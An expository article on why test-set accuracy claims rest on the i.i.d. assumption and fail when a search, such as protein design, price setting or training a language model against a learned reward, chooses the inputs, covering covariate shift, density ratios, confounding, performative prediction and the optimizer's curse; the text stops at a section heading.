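# The i.i.d. assumption in predictive modelling, and why it fails when a search chooses the inputs

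## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what a test score measures

Data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution. The usual accuracy figure for a predictive model depends on the assumption that its data are i.i.d. A developer fits the model to one part of the data, measures its errors on the rest, and takes the result as a forecast of how the model will do on new cases. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The forecast is usually good when new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. It can be very bad when somebody uses the model to search for the input with the best predicted outcome, as engineers do with product designs, biologists with proteins, and AI developers when they train a language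 model to score well on a learned measure of quality.

### Inputs, outcomes and the distribution P

An input is the information about a case that goes into the model, and the outcome is what the model has to predict. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use papayas as their example. The input is a papaya's colour and softness, and the outcome is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 if it isn't. The training data are a list of papayas that somebody has tasted. A learning algorithm turns the list into a fitted model, a function that takes colour and softness and returns a prediction for a papaya nobody has tasted. Outcomes can also be continuous, such as a person's height or the brightness of a fluorescent protein.

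The training distribution, written P, is the distribution of inputs from which the training and test data come. In the papaya example, P is how often the market stall has a hard green papaya, a soft orange one, and so on. Nobody knows P exactly; it is an idealisation of the process that produced the data. The relation between inputs and outcomes is separate from P and may be noisy, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. Textbooks often combine the two into a single distribution over input-outcome pairs. Keeping them separate is useful here because a search changes which inputs come up but not the relation between inputs and outcomes.

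A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For continuous outcomes, the common choices are the squared and the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. The right choice depends on the user. *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025), a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, gives the example of a house fire alarm. A missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so it would be silly to count the two errors equally.

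The quantity of interest is the true average error, which is the expected loss on a fresh draw from P. Nobody can observe it directly, but anyone can compute the test error, which is the average loss on held-out data. An accuracy claim is a claim that these two errors are close.

### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

The abbreviation i.i.d. joins two conditions, and either can fail without the other.

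Suppose a buyer picks one papaya at random and enters it in the data a thousand times. The entries are identically distributed, because each one, taken alone, has the same distribution as any random papaya. But they are not independent, since any one entry determines the rest, and the thousand rows hold only as much information as one. Seldin gives the exercise of finding identically distributed variables with values 0 and 1 whose average always differs from their expected value by at least one half. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and copy the result n times. The expected value is 1/2, but the average is either 0 or 1, however large n is. Real data often have milder forms of this dependence, for instance when they include several scans of one patient or a family of nearly identical protein sequences.

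Now suppose the buyer picks 500 papayas at random from one farm in June and 500 from another farm in December. No pick influences another, so the picks are independent, but the two batches follow different distributions. The average error over all 1,000 papayas may not match the average error for either farm.

Neither condition requires all inputs to be equally likely. Some inputs may be very common under P and others extremely rare. Rolls of a loaded die, for example, are i.i.d. as long as it is the same die each time and no roll affects the next.

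A weaker condition, exchangeability, often suffices. A sequence of data points is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data can be dependent. For example, when cards are drawn from a shuffled deck without being put back, a king in first place makes a king in second place less likely, yet each position has the same 4 in 52 chance of a king and every order is equally probable. A test set picked at random from a finite pool of cases is exchangeable for the same reason. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, a method for which exchangeability is enough. It replaces the single predicted number with a set of plausible outcomes, and when training and test points are exchangeable, the set contains the true outcome at a guaranteed rate, whatever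 the model.

Exchangeability alone does not ensure that an average approaches the true mean as the sample grows. A thousand copies of one coin flip are exchangeable, since they are all equal and reordering them changes nothing, but their average is just the result of that one flip. To say how close a test average is likely to be to the true mean, one needs independence or something near it, such as random sampling without replacement.

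### From a test score to an accuracy claim

Suppose a model errs on 8% of its test points and its developer announces that it is 92% accurate. The announcement is about future cases, and the evidence is about past ones. Four premises connect them:

1. The test points come from P.
2. The test points are independent of one another.
3. Nobody used the test points to build or choose the model.
4. The future cases also come from P.

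The test error is an unbiased estimate of the model's true average error if the test points come from P and the model was already fixed. The expected loss on each test point then equals the true average error, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds even if the test points are not independent, and it holds for a test set of any size. A single test papaya gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but a useless one, because the estimate is always 0% or 100%.

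Independence makes a larger test set more informative than a single papaya. When the losses are independent, lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel, and the variance of the average of n losses is the variance of one loss divided by n. If the test set were n copies of one papaya, the losses would all be equal and averaging them would not reduce the variance.

The requirement that nobody used the test points is the one people most often break without noticing. Seldin explains it through exchangeability. If the model was fixed beforehand, swapping one test point for a fresh draw from P leaves the model unchanged, and the fresh point could equally have been in the test set from the start. If the developer had fitted the model to the original point, the swap could have produced a different model, so the two points are no longer interchangeable. For example, a nearest-neighbour model copies the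 outcome of the most similar training point, so its error on its training data is zero (barring identical inputs with different outcomes), however badly it does on other data.

In another of Seldin's examples, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample consists of n random draws, and the learning algorithm may pick any mapping from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some mapping fits the sample perfectly, so the measured error is 0. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the mapping's predictions for them are guesses, so the true average error is at least 1/4.

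Once a developer uses a data set to choose between models, the winner's score on that set is no longer an unbiased estimate, even if the data is called a "test set". For example, a developer might score a nearest-neighbour model on the test set, dislike the result, score a neural network on the same set and keep the better of the two. An unbiased estimate for the chosen model would then need fresh data.

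The premise about future cases is the only one that no handling of the existing data can secure. Shuffling the data before the split makes the test points exchangeable with the training points, but it doesn't make next year's cases exchangeable with either. Seldin generally recommends shuffling, but for a time-ordered series of product reviews suggests training on the earlier reviews and testing on the later ones, which gives some idea of how much the reviews drift. A model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on Twitter, although both are in English, and testing it on held-out *Journal* articles would not reveal the problem.

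Using a model can break the i.i.d. assumption. Seldin notes that past data can predict congestion on a network link, but the predictions stop being valid if an operator uses them to reroute traffic. Seldin concludes that the standard guarantees do not apply where a deployed algorithm changes its surroundings.

### How close the test error comes to the truth

With the premises in place, one can calculate how far the test error is likely to stray. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963 and applies to averages of independent quantities with a limited range. For a loss between 0 and 1, write $\hat{L}$ for the test error on n points and $L$ for the true average error. Then for any δ between 0 and 1,

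$$\Pr\left(|L-\hat{L}| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right) \le \delta.$$

For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. The margin is √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043 with 1,000 test points and √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.014 with 10,000. The model that erred on 8% of 1,000 test points therefore has a true average error between roughly 3.7% and 12.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many points, and a margin of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

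The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set. The true average error is fixed, and the measured error differs from it by more than the margin in at most one test set in twenty. Nobody can tell from a test set alone whether it is one of these. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who saw only those flips would be badly wrong about the coin.

The formula does not depend on the number of features, the complexity of the model or the shape of P, so the margin is the same for a two-feature papaya rule and for a neural network with billions of parameters. Because the bound is so general, the margin can be wider than necessary. When the losses vary little, for instance because errors are rare, related inequalities such as Bernstein's give narrower margins. The bound also holds for random sampling without replacement, so the test set can be drawn from a finite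 pool.

The margin can also account for a choice among several models, as long as the developer fixes the list of candidates before looking at the test set. With M candidates, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). For a thousand candidates and 1,000 test points, the margin grows only from 0.043 to about 0.073, and it then holds for all thousand models at once, including whichever one looks best. It still applies only to each model's average error over draws from P, and not to the error at an input that somebody chooses.

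### An average over P, and nothing narrower

The guarantee relates two averages, $L$ and $\hat{L}$, and implies nothing about any single input. A model with a true average error of 1% may be wrong every time on some kind of papaya, provided that kind makes up no more than 1% of what the stall sells.

The gap is wider still for rare inputs. Suppose P gives a set of inputs a total probability of one in a million, and the model is wrong on all of them. This adds 0.000001 to the true average error. A test set of 10,000 points will contain none of these inputs about 99 times in 100, so the test error will almost certainly be the same whether the model is right or wrong on all of them. The test is still working correctly, because it measures an average over P, and these inputs contribute almost nothing to that average.

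Conformal prediction has the same limit, even though it attaches a set of plausible outcomes to each individual prediction. A 90% set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time over random draws of the training and test data together. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that this does not give the probability for a particular input. The sets could miss the true outcome for every input in some small group and still meet the 90% target.

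### Probably approximately correct learning

Hoeffding's bound applies to a model that already exists. The corresponding guarantee for the learning process is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and it began with *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). A class of functions is now usually called PAC learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every function in the class, every distribution P, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. To succeed, the algorithm must take enough i.i.d. examples from P and return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fitted model whose true average error under P is at most ε. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and "approximately" refers to ε, the error allowed even when the sample is representative.

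Valiant's own version concerned logical formulas over true-or-false variables and used a single number for both tolerances, though Valiant remarked that two would be more precise. Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S different types. The task is to find out from a random sample what types there are. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to see, with probability above 1 − 1/h, types that cover all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten types and h = 100, about 2,920 draws are enough to be 99% sure that the types still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn, however the types are distributed. There may well be such unseen types, and a person who searched the urn for the oddest marble would be likely to find one of them.

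"Every distribution P" means that the learner need not know P or assume anything about its shape. The definition uses the same P to supply the examples and to weight the errors, so it does not imply that a model learned under one distribution will do well under another. Valiant also let the learner ask about inputs of its own choosing, through an "oracle" that could be a human expert or a database, but he still weighted the final error by the natural frequency of the examples.

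### Maximising the fitted model

All of this helps a user who takes cases as they come and wants to know how often the predictions will be wrong. Many people who fit models want something else. Fannjiang and colleagues describe a protein engineer who has a set of sequences and a laboratory measurement of each one's fitness, such as how brightly it fluoresces. She wants a new sequence that is fitter than any of these, so she fits a regression model to the measurements and searches for a sequence with a higher predicted fitness than any in the data. Fannjiang and colleagues coined the term feedback covariate shift for this set-up.

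The simplest version of the task is to find the input $\hat{x}$ that maximizes a fitted model $\hat{f}$, and to report $\hat{f}(\hat{x})$ as the result to expect when someone makes $\hat{x}$ and measures it. The same report gives the model's test error, computed on held-out draws from $P$, as the reason to believe that prediction.

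## How a search over inputs breaks the assumption

The test error is a weak reason to believe that prediction, even when the data are perfect. Take a grower who wants to know how much fertiliser to use. Write x for the dose and suppose that the true gain in yield is f(x) = 2x − x². The doses in her data are uniform between 0 and 1, the measurements have no noise, and there are so many of them that sampling error is negligible. She fits the straight line with the smallest mean squared error under P. Its slope is the covariance of dose and gain divided by the variance of the dose. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. A least-squares line also passes through the point of means, here a dose of 1/2 and a gain of 2/3, so the fitted model is

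$$\hat f(x) = \tfrac{1}{6} + x.$$

The line looks like a good model. The gains have a variance of 4/45 and the variance left around the line is 1/180, so the line explains 93.75% of the variance. The typical error, the square root of 1/180, is about 0.075. Both figures will hold on held-out draws from P.

Suppose the grower can use any dose from 0 to 3. The line keeps rising, so the search picks x = 3, where the line predicts a gain of 3.17. The true gain there is −3, the worst in the range. The prediction is off by 6.17, about 83 times the typical error.

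If she searches only from 0 to 1, the range of her data, the search correctly picks x = 1, where f peaks. But the predicted gain there is 1.17, while the true gain is 1. The line lies above the curve by 1/6 − x(1 − x), which is largest at the two ends of the interval, so no other dose in the range has a larger error.

Overestimating the value of the chosen input is therefore a separate problem from choosing a bad input. Regret, the true value of the best available input minus the true value of the chosen one, is 4 in the wide search and 0 in the narrow one. The overestimate is 6.17 in the wide search and 0.17 in the narrow one. The narrow search finds the best available dose, but a grower who has already sold the predicted crop will harvest slightly less than they sold.

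The test error would be the same whatever the curve did beyond x = 1. But a prediction can still be correct after the search leaves P. If the grower had fitted a quadratic, she would have recovered f exactly, and the search from 0 to 3 would have returned x = 1 with a correct prediction of 1. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) make the same point about protein design in *Is novelty predictable?*, where they write that the problem disappears to the extent that the model captures the true causal mechanism, but that engineers almost surely don't have such a model. The grower can't use the test error to check whether she has one, because a wrong model can score nearly as well under P as the right one.

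### Feedback covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs (covariates) while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In feedback covariate shift, the new distribution also depends on the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues define it in three steps, where D is the training data.

1. The training data are i.i.d. Each input comes from P, and its outcome follows from a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes, which may be noisy.
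2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, $Q_D$.
3. The new input comes from $Q_D$, and its outcome follows from the same relation as in step 1.

Step 2 usually uses a fitted model, but the definition allows any rule that turns a data set into a distribution, as long as the rule ignores the order of the data points.

Gradient ascent is a common choice. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe a search that starts from an input in the data and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

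$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_k).$$

Here η sets the step size. After a fixed number of steps, 50 in their experiments, the search returns the last x as its design. "Design" is the usual word in engineering and biology for a chosen input. Given the data and the starting point, the procedure is deterministic, so $Q_D$ puts all its probability on a single input. In *Designs from data*, Kumar and Geng (2021) therefore write the design as x = A(D), a function of the data set.

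The search can also be random. Fannjiang and colleagues studied two fluorescent proteins that differ at thirteen positions. Earlier laboratory work had measured the brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 variants that take each of these positions from one parent or the other. Fannjiang and colleagues drew 96, 192 or 384 variants at random, fitted a linear model with interactions between pairs of positions, and then sampled a new variant with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). They used λ = 0, where the predictions have no effect, and λ = 2, 4 and 6. Measured brightness at the blue wavelength runs from about 0.09 to 1.61. If the predictions for two variants differ by that whole range, the sampler is 21 times as likely to produce the one predicted to be brighter at λ = 2, and about 9,000 times as likely at λ = 6.

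Training a language model against a learned reward fits the definition too. The inputs are the language model's answers, the learned reward is the fitted model that scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common.

A search doesn't change the relation between inputs and outcomes (step 3). A given protein's brightness depends on its chemistry, however someone came to make it. A dose of 3 loses the grower 3 units of yield whether she picked it with a fitted model or at random. But the model gets this relation wrong at the inputs the search chooses.

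### A new distribution and a dependent input

A test score estimates the error on future cases that are drawn from the distribution P and are independent of the training data. A search usually violates both conditions, but it can violate one without violating the other.

In the fertiliser example, only the distribution changes. With unlimited noiseless data, every sample gives the same line and every search from 0 to 3 ends at x = 3, so the chosen dose doesn't depend on which sample the grower got. The change of distribution alone turns a predicted gain of 3.17 into a loss of 3.

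For the opposite case, suppose two tomato varieties are equally common under P and have the same true yield. A model predicts each variety's yield from a few noisy measurements, and the grower plants the variety with the higher prediction. By symmetry, each variety wins half the time. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the chosen variety therefore has exactly the distribution P, and a comparison of input distributions would show no shift. The prediction for the winner is still too high on average, because a variety tends to win when its measurement errors are favourable. (Selection among noisy estimates has its own theory, which needs no change of distribution.)

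Most real searches combine the two, which creates a timing problem. An engineer could fit a model to be accurate on the designs if she knew their distribution in advance, but, as Fannjiang and Listgarten point out, she learns it only after fitting the model and running the search. If she then refits the model for that distribution, the next search may produce a different one. They mention the option of refitting after every move of the search, so that the model stays accurate for the current inputs.

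### The density ratio

The density ratio says how much more likely an input is under the search's distribution than under the training distribution:

$$v(x) = \frac{q_D(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $q_D$ and $p$ are the densities of $Q_D$ and P. A ratio of 1 everywhere means that the search has changed nothing. A ratio of 50 at some x means that the search produces inputs like x fifty times as often as the process behind the data did.

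For any quantity g, such as the model's loss, the average of g under $Q_D$ equals the average of v × g under P, where v is the density ratio. So we can in principle estimate how the model will do on the search's inputs by weighting each held-out draw from P by its density ratio. This works only if P covers every input that $Q_D$ does. In the grower's wide search it doesn't, because no dose in the data exceeds 1, so no weighting of those doses can show what happens at 3.

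If the 8,192 protein variants are equally likely under P and a search returns the one with the highest prediction, the density ratio is 8,192 at that variant and 0 at all the others. A training set of 384 random variants has less than a 5% chance of containing it. If P is continuous, a search that returns a single best point has no finite density ratio, because every single point has probability zero under P.

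A softer search in one dimension shows how the ratio grows. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution, the prediction is simply x, and the search reweights P by exp(λx), as the protein sampler did. The new density is proportional to

$$e^{\lambda x}\,e^{-x^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\lambda)^2/2},$$

which is again a normal distribution with variance 1, but with its mean moved from 0 to λ. The density ratio is exp(λx − λ²/2), or exp(λ²/2) at the new mean.

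The usual measure of how much the old data still tell us is the effective sample size, the number of direct draws from the new distribution that would be about as informative as the reweighted data. For weights $v_i$ it equals (Σ$v_i$)²/Σ$v_i$². Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that with N points it is roughly N/ρ, where ρ is the average of v² under P. In the normal example,

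$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{2\lambda x - \lambda^2}\right] = e^{2\lambda^2 - \lambda^2} = e^{\lambda^2}.$$

For 10,000 training points, this gives:

| λ | Density ratio at the new mean | Expected training points beyond the new mean | Effective sample size (N/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 4,602 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1,587 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 228 | 183 |
| 3 | 90 | 13.5 | 1.2 |

At λ = 3, the 10,000 training points have an effective sample size of about one. Half of the search's inputs lie beyond x = 3, where there are only thirteen or fourteen training points.

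The figure of 1.2 is pessimistic because it is based on the variance of the reweighted average, which a few enormous weights dominate. The average of v² comes mostly from inputs near x = 2λ = 6, and a standard normal exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution. Here the KL divergence is λ²/2, so λ = 3 requires on the order of e^4.5 ≈ 90 draws, and 10,000 may still support a rough estimate. λ = 5 requires on the order of 268,000. By either measure, the number of draws needed grows exponentially in λ², but the variance-based number exceeds 10,000 at a smaller λ.

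The loss of information also depends on which inputs the search favours. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance of the achieved coverage of nominal 90% prediction sets (before division by the sample size) was 0.246 when the shift favoured inputs with large errors, 0.114 when it favoured inputs with small errors and 0.206 when it favoured neither. The variance can therefore differ by about a factor of two even when the effective sample size is the same.

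When there are many features, a search can move the inputs a long way without making any single feature look extreme. If the inputs have 100 independent standard normal features and the search moves the mean of each by only 0.3, the formula of Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives ρ = exp(100 × 0.3²) = e⁹. Moving the mean of one feature by three standard deviations would cause the same loss, but here someone who checked the features one at a time would find every value ordinary.

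People who run a search have an advantage over people who face a shift from outside, because they can often calculate or estimate the density ratio. Fannjiang and colleagues note that protein engineers often know P, because they built the training library by random substitutions with known probabilities, and that they control the search. Even when $Q_D$ has no formula, they can run the search many times on a computer and see which inputs it selects. However, even an exact density ratio doesn't restore the lost sample size.

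### Borderline cases

The definition still applies when the candidates themselves are i.i.d. Suppose a drug company receives a batch of compounds, all drawn from P, and tests only the one with the highest predicted activity. The tested compound doesn't follow the distribution P, because it was selected for its prediction. In the straight-line example, if the grower draws N doses uniformly from [0, 1] and takes the one with the highest prediction, the line overestimates that dose's gain by 1/6 − N/((N + 1)(N + 2)) on average. That is 0 for a single dose, 0.09 for the best of ten and 0.16 for the best of a hundred. The overestimate arises even though all the doses lie inside the range of the data and there is no noise.

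Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction from a batch of N limits the density ratio to at most N. If u is the share of P with a lower prediction than x, the ratio at x is N × u^(N−1). The average of its square is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so for the best of 1,000 candidates, 10,000 training points are about as informative as 20 points drawn from the distribution of selected candidates. A search that can construct its own inputs has no such limit.

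Prediction intervals have the same problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* warns that intervals with guaranteed average coverage may have much lower coverage among the units that a user follows up because their predictions exceed some threshold. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, discuss this problem for selections such as the top K candidates in drug discovery, and construct prediction sets whose coverage guarantee holds for the selected units.

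Splitting the data solves only part of the problem. An engineer can fit the model and run the search with one half of the data, and use the other half only to judge the result. Fannjiang and colleagues explain that once the first half is fixed, the model and the search are fixed too, so the second half is independent of the chosen input. But the second half still comes from P, so it measures the model's average error over P, not its error at the chosen input.

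Scoring the design with a second model fitted to the held-out half doesn't solve this either. It protects against noise in the first half that happened to favour the design. But in the fertiliser example both halves yield the same line, so the second model also predicts a gain of 3.17 at a dose of 3.

A sampler that only slightly favours high predictions is still a case of feedback covariate shift, because its distribution depends on the training data for every λ above 0. The i.i.d. guarantee therefore doesn't apply, but in practice this may not matter. The density ratio gives an idea of how much it does. With λ = 0.1 in the normal example, 10,000 points still have an effective sample size of 9,900, and the test error remains a good guide to the model's error on the sampler's average input.

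### Ordinary covariate shift

If the company picked compounds because they were cheap, the inputs would probably shift as well, but no model would have guided the choice. This would be ordinary covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting where the input distribution changes, the relation between input and outcome stays the same, and the test point is independent of the training data.

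"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" demonstrates the problem on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils, each with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. A quarter of the data was used to fit a linear regression, and another quarter to set 90% prediction intervals. The shifted test set was drawn from the remaining half, with sampling weights that depended exponentially on two of the features. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, the intervals covered 90.2% of the outcomes in the unshifted test data and 82.2% in the shifted data. Weighting the data by the known density ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%.

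The researchers had fixed those weights in advance, so the shift would have been the same whatever regression they had fitted. A search would have moved towards the inputs with the highest predictions from this regression, including any whose predictions were mistakenly high. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe this as the difference between a shift that people passively observe and one that they purposely induce.

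The dependence also complicates any correction. A correction for ordinary covariate shift can use one density ratio for all the data, but under feedback covariate shift, replacing a single training point can change the model and therefore the distribution the search would have produced. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore need a separate density ratio for each hypothetical training set in which the new point is swapped with an old one. If the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that no single data point affects the fitted model much, these ratios differ little and the ratio for ordinary covariate shift is a close approximation.

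### Tuning on a test set

Repeated tuning on a test set is also a search guided by data, but it searches over models rather than inputs. The relevant quantity is still the selected model's average error under P, which a fresh sample from P can estimate.

A fresh sample of doses between 0 and 1 would not help the grower. Even with a million more doses, she could find the same typical error of 0.075 and still lose her crop at a dose of 3.

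Choosing a model for use in design involves both kinds of search. Kumar and Geng observe that in ordinary prediction problems, a developer can use validation performance to choose settings such as model size and regularisation. This works because validation and test samples have the same distribution. In design, the developer needs to know how accurate the model is on inputs that the search has yet to produce, and Kumar and Geng list finding a good substitute for validation as an open problem. One heuristic they mention is to validate only on the best designs in a held-out set. This brings the validation data closer to the inputs of interest, but the search may still end beyond the range of that data.

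### Confounding

So far the relation between input and outcome has stayed fixed, but in pricing it often changes. Suppose a kiosk charges €2 for an ice cream on cool days and €3 on hot days, and sells 100 on a cool day and 200 on a hot one. A model fitted to its sales records will predict higher sales at the higher price. Its predictions will be accurate on held-out days, and next summer too if the kiosk keeps setting prices the same way. But an owner who uses the model to search for the best price will charge at least €3 every day, and on cool days she will sell fewer than 100.

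The weather is a confounder because it influenced both the price and the sales. Sales on days when the price happened to be €3 are therefore not the sales that would result from setting the price to €3. The owner needs to know what would happen if they set the price, and more data of the same kind won't show that.

Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, give an example in which past sales data cannot determine which price is more profitable. A campus shop buys hooded sweatshirts for $19 and has sold them at $20 on some days and $28 on others. Average daily sales were 10/9 at the lower price and 1/9 at the higher. One consultant assumes these averages are the demand that each price would cause. She expects a daily profit of about $1.11 at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20. Another builds a model in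 which demand at $28 would have been higher on the days when the shop charged $20 than on the days when it charged $28. He expects about $1.07 at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28. Both models reproduce the historical frequencies of prices and sales exactly, so no held-out sample of past sales could be used to choose between them.

Predictive models can still be useful for setting prices. Bertsimas and Kallus stress that only the value of the final decision matters, and a wrong demand curve can lead to a price near the right one. In data on loan interest rates, they found that the prices chosen by prediction were detectably suboptimal in some settings but not in others. A method that accounted for how the old rates were set recovered 36–70% of the profit lost by the predictive approach, under assumptions that make the causal effect identifiable.

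Confounding can occur without a search, since the same records would mislead an owner who picked €3 on a whim. If the kiosk had set each day's price by tossing a coin, the confounding would disappear, but a search that recommended €30 would still be extrapolating far beyond the data. Real pricing problems often involve both confounding and extrapolation. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation (2022)*, which concerns airline tickets, cautions that a demand model fitted directly to past sales can't generally make reasonable predictions for prices outside the observed range, or for prices that depart from the pricing policy that produced the data.

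### Performative prediction

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change because somebody acts on the prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. They replace the single fixed distribution with a map from models to distributions, in which a model with parameters θ leads to data from 𝒟(θ), a distribution over both inputs and outcomes.

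They illustrate this with a biased coin. The input X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of heads of 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the prediction affects the coin when ε isn't zero. With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and no model in use (θ = 0), an input of +1 gives heads 70% of the time. A developer who fits the model to such data gets θ = 0.2 and predicts 70%, but once the model is in use, the actual probability becomes 72%. Repeated refitting raises θ until it settles at μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.222, where the prediction and the actual probability are both 72.2%.

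Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, but the error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. There the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 72.5% of the time. This mismatch adds some error, but the stronger prediction also makes the coin a little less random, which reduces the error by more.

In this example, the outcome for a given input changed after deployment, whereas feedback covariate shift holds that relationship fixed. Nobody searched for a good input, and the inputs +1 and −1 can be as common after deployment as before. The mathematical framework of performative prediction covers both cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* describes a map that can alter both the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the outcomes given the inputs, so feedback covariate shift is formally the special case in which only the input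 distribution changes. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)*, researchers in the field look for models that work well on the distributions those models induce. The protein engineer has a different aim, and would accept a model with large errors on other proteins if it led her to a brighter one.

Whether the relation is fixed is partly a matter of judgement. Methods that correct for covariate shift assume that it is and that the density ratio is right, and Pournaderi calls both premises unverifiable. A user who can measure some outcomes under the new distribution can test a consequence of the two premises by comparing the sizes of the model's errors there with those in the reweighted old data. A clear mismatch refutes at least one of the premises, but a match doesn't establish either. For example, if the model used to predict 2 units too much for some input and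 now predicts 2 units too little, the error is the same size even though the relation has changed.

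## Why the best-looking option is overestimated even when every estimate is unbiased

When two tomato varieties are equally good, a grower who plants the one with the higher predicted yield will usually harvest less than predicted, even though both varieties are common under P and neither prediction is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper is about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, but its argument applies to any choice among noisy estimates.

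Suppose there are n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. The estimates are unbiased if, for fixed true values, each is right on average, that is, E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ for every option. The decision maker picks the option k with the highest estimate. The optimizer's curse is that the expected overestimate, E[V_k − μ_k], is positive unless the same truly best option always has the highest estimate.

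### The proof

Let m be the option with the highest true value. Nobody knows which option this is, but it doesn't depend on the measurements. Then

$$V_k-\mu_k \;\ge\; V_m-\mu_k \;\ge\; V_m-\mu_m.$$

The first inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for m, which averages zero because that estimate is unbiased. The overestimate on the left therefore averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require normal errors, equal noise or independence between the options.

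Writing the same quantities as an equation shows where the overestimate comes from:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_k-\mu_k] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[V_k-V_m] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_m-\mu_k].$$

The last term is the expected regret. The term before it is how much the highest estimate exceeds the estimate for the truly best option, on average. Neither can be negative, so the expected overestimate is at least as large as the expected regret.

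### How large the overestimate is

In the simplest case, n options have equal true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overestimate of the best-looking option is then the largest of n standard normal draws. Ben-Haim (2019) derives the distribution of this maximum in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If F(v) is the chance that one draw is below v, the chance that all n are below v is F(v)ⁿ. The mean of this distribution is the expected overestimate.

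| Number of options | Expected overestimate | Chance that the winner's estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If a laboratory measures 100 equally bright proteins with a noise standard deviation of 4 units, the highest reading will be about 10 units too high on average. The overestimate grows more slowly as options are added, so going from 10 options to 1,000 only about doubles it.

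Errors that the options share cause less overestimation. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, and it exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. Predictions from one fitted model often share errors because the same training points influence the predictions for similar inputs. A thousand near-identical candidates may therefore cause no more overestimation than a handful with independent errors.

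Even a single candidate can be overestimated if it has to pass a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers loops that measure proposed changes to a language-model system and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement is unbiased, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e. If the loop accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements show an average improvement of about 0.53e, which is 1.53e too high.

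### Disappointment after a correct choice

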